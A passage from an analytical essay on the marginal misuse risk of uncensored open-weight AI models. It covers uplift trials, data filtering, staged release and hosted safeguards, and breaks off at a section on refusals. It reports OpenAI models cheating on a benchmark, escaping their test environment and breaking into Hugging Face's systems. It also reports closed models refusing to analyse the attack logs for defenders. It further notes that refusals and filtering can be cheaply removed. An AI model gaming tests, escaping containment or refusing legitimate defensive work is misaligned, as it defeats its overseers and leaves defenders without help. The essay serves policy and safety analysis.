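Past experience with books is a good guide to models only if people can do much the same things with both. The table compares an ordinary library, a traditional search engine and an uncensored model on the user's own machine.

| | Library or textbook | Search engine | Uncensored local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | The reader must know where to look | The user needs the right terms | A plain question is enough, but the answer may be wrong |
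| Combining sources | Left to the reader | Left to the user | The model attempts it |
| Adapting to the reader's situation | None | Only if someone has posted about a similar case | On request |
| Correcting the reader's errors | None | Through forums, if someone replies | On request, with mistakes |
| Doing the task | None | None | Text, images and software |
| Effort and money | Days or weeks of reading, at little cost | Hours or days, at little cost | Minutes per question, after buying or renting a suitable computer |
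| Records held by others | Loans and purchases | Searches and visits | Perhaps the download |
| Other people | Librarians and booksellers | Forum members, if the user asks them | None |

The sceptics' comparison works best for finding and combining facts, though even here models have gone beyond retrieval. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that new models could surface information that experts struggle to find online, and write better technical plans than experts with doctorates. Sceptics can answer that this saves a few weeks of reading, and that anyone unwilling to do that reading is unlikely to spend months in a laboratory. That seems right for long projects, but it is less convincing for a scam or simple malware, where the research may be most of the work and the effort alone used to put people off.

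Books cannot adjust their instructions to a reader's equipment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that every protocol needs such adjustment because water, reagents and local expertise differ. Conversation with a model could be most useful here, but people could get tailored advice before AI. In August 1996, Justice Department staff watched someone on an internet discussion group ask for the recipe of a military explosive and receive a detailed formula the next day. Another participant, who complained that a recipe had nearly blown his arms off, got mostly mockery. Strangers on a forum may be unhelpful or mistaken, and some may be police officers. A local model is available at any hour, and its user doesn't risk asking a police officer for help.

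*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that leading models had overtaken human experts at spotting mistakes in biological protocols. Open-weight models did worse, and the best scored 21.6 per cent on one troubleshooting test. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that AI-written protocols contain critical errors, which a non-expert cannot recognise. Bad advice may even protect the public, since *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that misleading answers can raise users' confidence while leading them to pursue approaches that fail. The same study still concludes that models enable more people to do biological work on a computer. Controlled trials with novices test these claims more directly than expert benchmarks do.

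Private access to information predates local models. A person could always buy a textbook with cash and read it at home, and sceptics can add that a laptop full of saved conversations would make better evidence in court than a book on a shelf. But books never combined privacy with advice tailored to the reader. Such advice used to require another person, who might refuse, lose patience or call the police. The sceptics' best reply is that accomplices and teachers also provide physical help, money and courage. A model can't provide physical help or money, though its encouragement might make a user bolder.

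### Producing a thing and advising on it

The comparison with libraries is weakest where a model can do the task itself. The reader of a photo-editing manual still has to learn the skill, whereas an image model produces the fake photograph. That image is itself the harmful object, and making it takes no materials or skill.

A program either runs or fails, usually within seconds and at almost no cost. A model working as an agent can write code, run it, read the error message and try again. It can therefore do much of the trial and error that teaches a programmer tacit skill, and the user may need to understand very little of it.

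In a physical task, the model's output is only advice. A person must obtain the materials, handle them and notice when something goes wrong, then describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Feedback is slow and sometimes takes the form of an injury. In 1996 two boys aged 11 and 14 in Massachusetts burned themselves badly while following instructions from the internet. Suppliers, neighbours and police may also notice someone buying the materials or doing the work, however good the instructions are.

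Sceptics apply this argument even to software and images. Free hacking tools existed before language models, and an attacker who has written a malicious program still has to get it past the victim's defences. People were also faking sexual images with Photoshop long before AI could generate them. How much a model adds to these harms therefore depends on what people could already do without it.

### The marginal-risk framework

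The most influential method for making that comparison comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Their framework, which borrows from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

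1. Identify the threat: the harm, how it would happen, who would commit it and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

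Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six did not show that open models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong. The fourth step can use different baselines, such as a library or a hosted model with working safeguards, and a model may add little to one but a good deal to the other. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer and ask analysts to check how well those models' safeguards work, which is the term *g* in the formula.

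Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Hackers, from individuals to states, already had automated tools, some of them free. Defenders used similar tools, layered their protections and paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating such searches with open models. Monitoring a closed model would not necessarily have helped, because a search for flaws looks much the same whether the user means to fix them or exploit them. Defenders could also use AI themselves. The low rating rests on the assumption that they would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

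Open models did, however, add a great deal to the harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent. The harm was already common, and an earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But once someone had trained an open model to depict a particular person, people without editing skills could make as many images as they liked. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to several real incidents. Existing defences were mostly efforts to remove images from large platforms. Because the models could run on a phone or laptop, stopping their spread was generally not feasible, but it was feasible to act against models made specifically for this purpose and against distribution of the images. Existing models would remain open to misuse even if later ones had robust safeguards.

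The low rating for vulnerability searches applies to the models of early 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The assumption that defenders have better tools may still hold, but only while that gap lasts.

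As its creators acknowledged, the framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and it cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Many small increments

Marginal risk has since become a common test in the AI industry. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says safety frameworks are especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Tse and colleagues would base the checks on an open-weight release on how it compares with the best closed models, with the most intensive testing for any release that surpasses them. They also observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

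OpenAI used this reasoning when it released gpt-oss in 2025. It had concluded that the models were not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls that comparison a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations, so a developer making the same comparison the next month would have had more models to cite.

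Releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can together add an unacceptable amount. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises the number of people capable of misuse by no more than 10 per cent over the models already available. If 100 people are capable at the start and ten releases each use the full allowance, the number reaches about 259, even though every release met the rule. A rule that capped the total rise at 50 per cent above the original 100 would have stopped the fifth release.

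*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total rises undetected. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that standards could also fall suddenly if one company lowered its safeguards and many others followed. The essay *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can make any increase look small by releasing in smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1 per cent a month would together add 10 per cent. It concedes that such sums can exaggerate because risks overlap. With misuse, for example, a second model adds nobody to *U* if it helps only people the first model had already made capable.

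*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests that developers say which of two baselines they use when they assess a model's risk. A pre-AI baseline is the world before modern AI, for instance the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

The post-AI and pre-AI baselines are useful for different decisions. The post-AI baseline shows what withholding one more model would achieve, which may be very little if an equally capable model is already free to download. When published weights set this baseline, it can hardly ever fall, because nobody can withdraw them. The pre-AI baseline shows how much danger all the models together have added, and so how much defences have to handle. It is also the baseline to use when testing the claim that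 libraries and textbooks already offer as much.

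## The case for accepting the spread and strengthening defences

Some people accept that uncensored models will make more people capable of harm, but doubt that withholding weights can prevent this. They would instead work on making attacks fail. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks they should rely less on guardrails and export bans and do more to secure public and private systems.

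He argues that open-weight models are already good enough for routine hacking and that their refusals are easy to remove. He also doubts hosted safeguards, because a provider can't tell a criminal from a hired security tester without knowing the person's intent. He cites an unskilled hacker who used hosted models to break into at least 14 companies while claiming to have permission. In the formula's terms, he thinks *g* is low for hacking and *c* is rising.

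Uren was responding to a warning from the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the chiefs expect AI to transform both attack and defence within months. They urge organisations to disconnect systems that needn't be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for breaches. They admit that none of this advice is new. Uren takes the warning to mean that governments can no longer reserve offensive AI for well-meaning users, but the chiefs never mention open weights, and their advice would hold even if every model were hosted.

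The best argument for strengthening defences is that a well-defended server resists attackers whichever model they use, so better defences don't depend on *g*, *c* or *a*. They reduce *U*, because some people would now fail even with a model's help, and they also hinder the experts whom the formula leaves out.

Developers can't recall weights that are already public, but they can still hold back a new model for a while, and the delay may be useful. The framework by Tse and colleagues makes society's resilience one of the conditions for release, so whether a model is safe to publish depends partly on whether defences can absorb the extra risk. On that view, weak defences are a reason to delay release as well as to strengthen them.

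### What open weights offer

Withholding weights would also have disadvantages. An organisation whose data must stay on its premises can use a local model, and people can adapt one to languages and professions that commercial providers neglect. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model its users have downloaded. Fable 5's customers did not have this protection and lost access for almost three weeks in June 2026.

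Researchers need weights to study how models work inside. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 essay by the American open-weight model developer Thinking Machines, researchers learned through such study that refusals are shallow and depend on a feature of the model that a user can remove. This finding helps both people who want to strengthen refusals and people who want to remove them.

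An incident in July 2026 showed that open-weight models can help defenders when closed models refuse. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

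The incident shows that refusals can obstruct a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for giving everyone ungated access, since a provider could offer verified security teams a more permissive hosted model, as OpenAI already does. But a team would have to enrol before the emergency and be willing to send its logs to an outside company, which in this case might be the one whose models had broken in.

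NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when more models are in use. Axios observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign an industry letter supporting open weights, and its chief executive objects that nobody can revoke or update weights once they are released. OpenAI and Google are exceptions to the pattern, since they also sell mostly closed models but signed the letter.

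Weidmann, who created Heretic, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their position will become permanent. This is an argument for uncensored models in particular, whereas the arguments from privacy and research mostly support access to weights and only sometimes the absence of refusals. In practice, access to weights and access to uncensored models are hard to separate, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Publishing weights doesn't distribute power evenly, though, since the largest models still need hardware that few people have.

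The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Tse and colleagues cite it, accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. That balance could well vary by harm, because some harms are much easier to defend against.

### Harms that have no patch

Uren's argument is strongest for software, because a vendor can write a fix once and every customer can install it. But many customers are slow to install fixes, especially where equipment has a long update cycle, and unsupported systems get none. AI can help defenders find flaws sooner, but it also helps attackers exploit them on machines that haven't been updated. Thinking Machines regards the net effect as uncertain.

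People have no protection against a new pathogen comparable to a software patch. The nearest equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Writing in Transformer, three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommend making this screening stricter. Like a patch, screening lets a limited number of suppliers protect everyone, whichever model the customer consulted. It fails if the attacker can get the material from a supplier that doesn't screen, and it does nothing once a pathogen is spreading.

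For chemical weapons, the same researchers point to the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which assesses how new technologies affect the treaties. The board can warn governments but doesn't stop an attack. Controls on materials help when the ingredients are rare, but they help much less with explosives made from household items, because too many people buy those items for innocent reasons.

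Fake sexual images are harder still to defend against, because the person depicted has nothing to install and no supplier to rely on. Hosted image services can label their output as AI-made, but Tse and colleagues note that people who run a model themselves can omit or remove the labels. Even a reliable label would do little for the victim, since the image can humiliate them whether or not viewers believe it. Removing the images and pursuing their distributors usually happens after some of the harm is done. Accepting the spread of models therefore places a much heavier burden on these victims than on a company with a good security team.

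### What a delay is worth

AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. How much defenders gain from that time depends on how fast they act. Suppose a new hosted model reveals a set of flaws, vendors fix them immediately, and each month half of the machines still exposed install the fixes. After seven months fewer than 1 per cent of machines remain exposed, but after four months about 6 per cent do, which is eight times as many.

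If a tenth of the machines can never be updated, however, the figures are about 11 and 16 per cent. Most of the remaining targets would be those machines, which no delay would have protected, so the Five Eyes chiefs' advice on old systems matters as much as their advice on patching.

Defenders also need access to the stronger model during the delay. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. For biological harm, a few months may be too short to pass a DNA screening law or build new laboratories. The delay would still give governments warning of what open-weight models may soon do, and keep *c* lower in the meantime.

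### Measures between open and closed

Developers and hosting sites can take measures that reduce the risk of open weights without keeping every model closed. These measures affect different terms of the formula.

| Measure | Term | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | *c* | The local model knows less about the harmful subject | Users can train the knowledge back in or supply it themselves |
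| Staged release | *c* | Local users wait while defenders prepare | The effect on *c* ends when the weights are published |
| Testing before release | *c* | The developer can withhold or change a dangerous model | Another developer may publish a similar one |
| Moderation by hosting platforms | *a* | Uncensored copies become harder to find | Copies circulate elsewhere |

None of them affects *g* much, which depends on the safeguards around hosted models. Staged release may help a little, because the provider can watch how people misuse the model and improve its filters.

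### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), reports the most detailed test of filtering in language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text, with and without documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. A keyword list flagged about 8 per cent of the documents. The strictest filter removed them all, while a milder one sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

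The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. When they had to judge each answer option separately, they scored no better than chance. Their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) of this training, whereas safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred.

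However, ten thousand steps can be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of reversing this filter at less than $100. They assume that the attacker has suitable text, and acknowledge that some attackers would lack the skill to train a model. But only one person has to succeed and share the retrained model for *c* to recover for everyone who finds that copy.

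Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The larger the model, the more the filter reduced its ability with viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins barely changed. At the largest size, most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses. Further training on the missing sequences restored the ability at every size, for at most about $80 of rented computing.

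Filtering training data by token can be more precise than dropping whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they dropped whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how much the model failed to learn, not the computing needed to teach it the subject afterwards, which would be far less than training a model from scratch.

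A user can also give the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered well. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this at first, but no model withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Sceptics make the same point about libraries, and the same reply applies, because a model can adapt the passage to its reader. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had directly compared a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject but can search for information with a knowledgeable one on complex, realistic tasks.

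Filtering also works better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field can build a fairly durable safeguard, while filtering out simple tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. It is unclear whether filtering can work against hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering may therefore be most useful in biology, where defenders are least able to patch weaknesses, though the evidence so far comes from models much smaller than the leading ones.

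### Releasing in stages and testing first

Thinking Machines proposes widening access to a model in stages. Selected defenders would first use the model on the company's servers and fix the weaknesses they find. Vetted groups could then train it for defensive work, and safety researchers could examine its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights, and the process could stop at any stage. The company sells hosted training, which is one of these stages.

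The company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or stopping. Tse and colleagues offer a rough scheme with three zones: full release when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, restricted or staged release when it is tolerable only with further measures, and suspension when a model crosses a red line.

Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, invited four outside organisations to examine Inkling, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models, so the company published the weights. But this comparison, which OpenAI also used for gpt-oss, relies on a baseline that shifts as new open-weight models are released.

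A developer that holds back a model can't make others do the same. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), an earlier report by the Centre for Future Generations researchers, found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company may freely release what another considers too dangerous. The report adds that licences forbidding harmful uses are little help because developers often cannot enforce them.

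### Moderation by hosting platforms

Once a model's weights are public, the sites that distribute them can still remove uncensored copies or ask for identification before a download. This would deter people who look for a ready-made copy with a quick search. Someone more patient could find a copy elsewhere or remove the original model's refusals without help.

Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that violate their policies, partly because there are so many models to check. According to Tse and colleagues, restrictions on an original model also tend to disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

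A platform can more easily justify removing a model built to produce sexual images of a particular person than a general model that doesn't refuse requests, which security researchers may also want. Moderation is therefore most promising for image abuse, where other defences are weakest. Banning general uncensored models would inconvenience legitimate users and might just move downloads elsewhere. Weidmann told NPR that he is already working to keep Heretic available if platforms begin taking down the models people make with it.

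## How much a model adds for people without expertise

Supporters of the overlap argument and sceptics disagree most about *U*, the number of ill-intentioned people whom a model would make capable. Researchers can't study would-be killers directly, but they can recruit ordinary people without training, set them a harmless task of similar difficulty and test whether a model helps.

### How an uplift trial works

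In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with access to a model, and a control group attempts the same task without it. The control group can usually use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, but no AI. The trial therefore directly tests the library objection, which holds that novices can already find everything they need without a model. If that is true, both groups should do equally well. A comparison with a control group that had no resources would show only that models contain useful information.

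A study may define success as answering exam questions correctly, writing a plan that experts rate highly or making something that works. Zhang warns that results are also sensitive to who takes part, how long they have and what they have to do.

In January 2024, the RAND Corporation and OpenAI published the results of early trials that covered only written work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that early controlled studies found limited evidence that models helped people more than the internet did. Two more trials followed in 2025, one in a laboratory and one on computers.

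### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

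Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody made anything dangerous. They told participants what to achieve but left them to work out the techniques and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

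A random draw put 76 people in the internet-only group and 77 in a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the draw. Participants in both groups could read discussion forums but could not post in them, or email or message outsiders for help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

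The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people did so using only the internet, and four did so using both the internet and models.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
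| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring out liquids precisely | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

A ratio above 1 favours the group with models, and the interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62 per cent of those without. That difference is significant on its own, but the researchers tested several tasks, and one such result could arise by chance.

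So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The completion rate with models could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than without them. In the earlier example of 100 ill-intentioned people, that would put *U* between zero and about seven, if the harmless tasks are a fair substitute for harmful ones.

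In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a project had five independent steps, a gain of that size on each would make the whole project about five times as likely to succeed. But in the same analysis, the researchers estimated a ratio of only 1.3 for the three core tasks together, perhaps because people who succeed at one task also tend to succeed at the others.

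People with models tended to get further in the tasks. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The results don't fully support either side. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a skill biologists have usually learned from a mentor, so that task depends less on tacit knowledge than many had assumed. But almost nobody in either group completed the core tasks, even though they had a laboratory and materials. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

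### Biology on a computer

A team from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities ran the other trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The "in silico" (computer-based) tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to writing code that designs pieces of DNA, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

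Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks. Each of them typically did one task in one condition. People working without models could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries.

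Novices answered about 17 per cent of questions correctly with models and about 5 per cent without, so models raised their accuracy to about three and a half times what it was. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices scored 41 per cent with models and 10 per cent without, while experts with internet access but no AI scored 31 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

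The gain is large, but the written results come from only ten people. Most were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. The researchers point out that these participants had little reason to cheat by using a model when they shouldn't. The participants may also have had little reason to persist when working without one, which would exaggerate the gain. Some had experience testing language models and writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

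The models in this trial kept their ordinary safeguards, but 89.6 per cent of participants with model access showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. The researchers conclude that the safeguards hardly mitigated dangerous use. That may be too strong, because benchmark questions are a mild test of safeguards. The virology test, for example, leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so models had less reason to refuse its questions than to refuse a request for help with a weapon. The figure is evidence that *g* was low for general questions about risky biology in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about openly harmful requests.

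### Why the gains differ

In a written test, a participant can hand in the model's answer. Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the best model scored 49 per cent and novices with models scored 25 per cent, so these novices would have scored higher by copying more. In a laboratory, a person has to turn the model's advice into a living culture or a correct piece of DNA, so copying the answer is not enough.

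Physical work also exposes errors that a novice can't see. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Participants with models placed their first orders for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no more likely to order the right ones. A wrong order can waste days, so such errors matter more in a laboratory than in a written test. In the computer trial, participants who said they were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45 per cent of the time with models and 35 per cent without.

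Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the laboratory study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access came to think models would have helped them more.

Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to use the models well. For example, two fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. If that is the explanation, practice and better software could narrow the gap between written and physical tasks. But people who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't be enough.

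Models produced no gain in one set of computer tasks, where participants with them scored 53 per cent and those without scored 58 per cent. Participants had received a scientific paper describing the main method, and the researchers suspect that this removed the need to search, where models could have helped most. The lack of gain once people had the right document supports the sceptics, but only weakly, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

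### What newer models can do

Both trials used models from mid-2025. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model in November, gives scores for 13 open models on some of the same tests. The table compares the best of these models, working alone, with the people in the computer trial.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with mid-2025 models | Experts | Best open-weight model of late 2026, alone |
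|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5% | 28% | 22% | 56% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% | 61% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 17% | 78% | Not given | 100% |

The comparison is rough because Reflection AI used later versions of the tests and left out virology questions that need images. Still, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48 per cent on the pathogen questions, above the 41 per cent that leading models averaged in the earlier trial. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks. The agents did better where they could rely on published knowledge than where the task called for new reasoning.

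Given these scores, a repeat of the computer trial would probably show a larger gain. The scores are weaker evidence about laboratory work, since the models of 2025 already did well on written tests but barely helped novices in the laboratory.

Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific background and no more than an undergraduate education. They had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, the company's own model, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. A specialist scored the plans, and 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

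The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because it had no internet-only group and compared the two models only with each other. One of the ten Kimi users did far better than the rest, and with so few people the true share of such users could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Refusals may also have lowered some scores. In a separate test, Beam refused 63 per cent of requests related to catastrophic biological harm, and an uncensored copy would refuse few or none. Reflection AI used the results to help justify releasing Beam, though it acknowledges the small sample and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

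### Hacking

Models should help more with hacking than with laboratory work, because they can write and run the software themselves. The best controlled evidence comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 40 people had eight hours to break into copies of the same test network and report the weaknesses they found. The researchers paired people of similar experience, then randomly assigned one person in each pair to use an AI coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and the other to work without any language model.

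People with the model scored 66 points on average, against 27 for those without, and the person with the model did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. The network had an outer zone that anyone could reach and internal systems behind a firewall. Everyone got into the outer zone, but only 3 of the 20 people without the model found weaknesses in the internal systems, compared with 13 of the 20 with it. The model cost roughly $7.50 per person, about 5 per cent of what the researchers paid each participant.

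All of these people had practical experience of authorised hacking, and most had worked on it independently for some time, so none were novices. The highest individual score without a model was 158, compared with 135 with one. The trial therefore doesn't show that a model can replace skill.

The trial still bears on *U*, which includes anyone who would fail alone but succeed with help, not only complete beginners. In the trial, 17 of 20 experienced people failed to get inside the network alone, and the model seems to have enabled about ten more people in a group that size to get in. When the researchers ran the same model without a person, it found 22 weaknesses in the outer zone but never got inside. Several participants succeeded after telling it to abandon an unpromising target or to try again after it had stopped. Someone with no experience might not know when to give those instructions.

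There is much less evidence on beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a learner with no experience of security testing through hacking competitions, and reports that an AI agent made it easier to start and sped up progress. Because it is a case study without a control group, it can't show how much of that progress came from the agent rather than ordinary practice. Criminal cases, such as that of the unskilled hacker Uren cites, are better evidence, but nobody knows what those people would have managed without a model.

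### What the trials leave out

Trial participants are not trying to hurt anyone, and an attacker might persist longer than a paid volunteer or might lack the patience to attend 39 sessions. The laboratory participants may also have been more capable than most people who wish to do harm. Those who took a reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with a general average of 100, and people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

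The trials are also short. Someone who attended every laboratory session had 156 hours, while a determined attacker could spend a year. More time might help people with models most, since they were already getting further through the steps. But it would also help people who had only the internet, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a longer trial.

Harmless substitutes leave out much of the difficulty of a real attack. Participants in the laboratory did not have to buy equipment, find materials without attracting attention or combine the separate tasks into one project. Those obstacles would stop many people with or without a model, so the number who became capable of a real attack would probably be smaller than the trial's results imply. The ban on asking other people for help may also have made models look more useful, because it denied the internet-only group help that people can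 normally get from a friend or a forum.

The overlap argument concerns the few people who might gain a great deal from a model even if the average gain is small. Suppose a model enables one novice in 100 to do something they otherwise could not. A group of 77 people, the number who had models in the laboratory trial, would have about a 46 per cent chance of including no such person. If it did include one, that person would raise the group's success rate by little more than one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Hong and colleagues checked whether people with different reasoning ability, or different earlier experience of biology or of models, benefited more than others, and found no group that did. But they could check this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

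For this reason a trial can provide good evidence that a model is dangerous but only weak evidence that it is safe. The machine learning researcher David Krueger made the same point about AI testing in general to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in remarks that Zhang quotes. A developer who finds no gain among 20 or even 150 volunteers has learned that the model gives most novices little help, but a model with published weights may reach millions of people.

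## How many misusers hosted safeguards stop

The overlap argument depends on hosted safeguards working, because a local model adds little for people a hosted model already helps. The higher *g* is, the more local models can add. Better safeguards still reduce the total number of capable misusers, unless everyone they stop finds a good enough local model.

*g* is hard to measure because it is a share of people, while tests of models mostly count refused requests and company reports mostly count closed accounts.

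### Refusals in a terrorism benchmark

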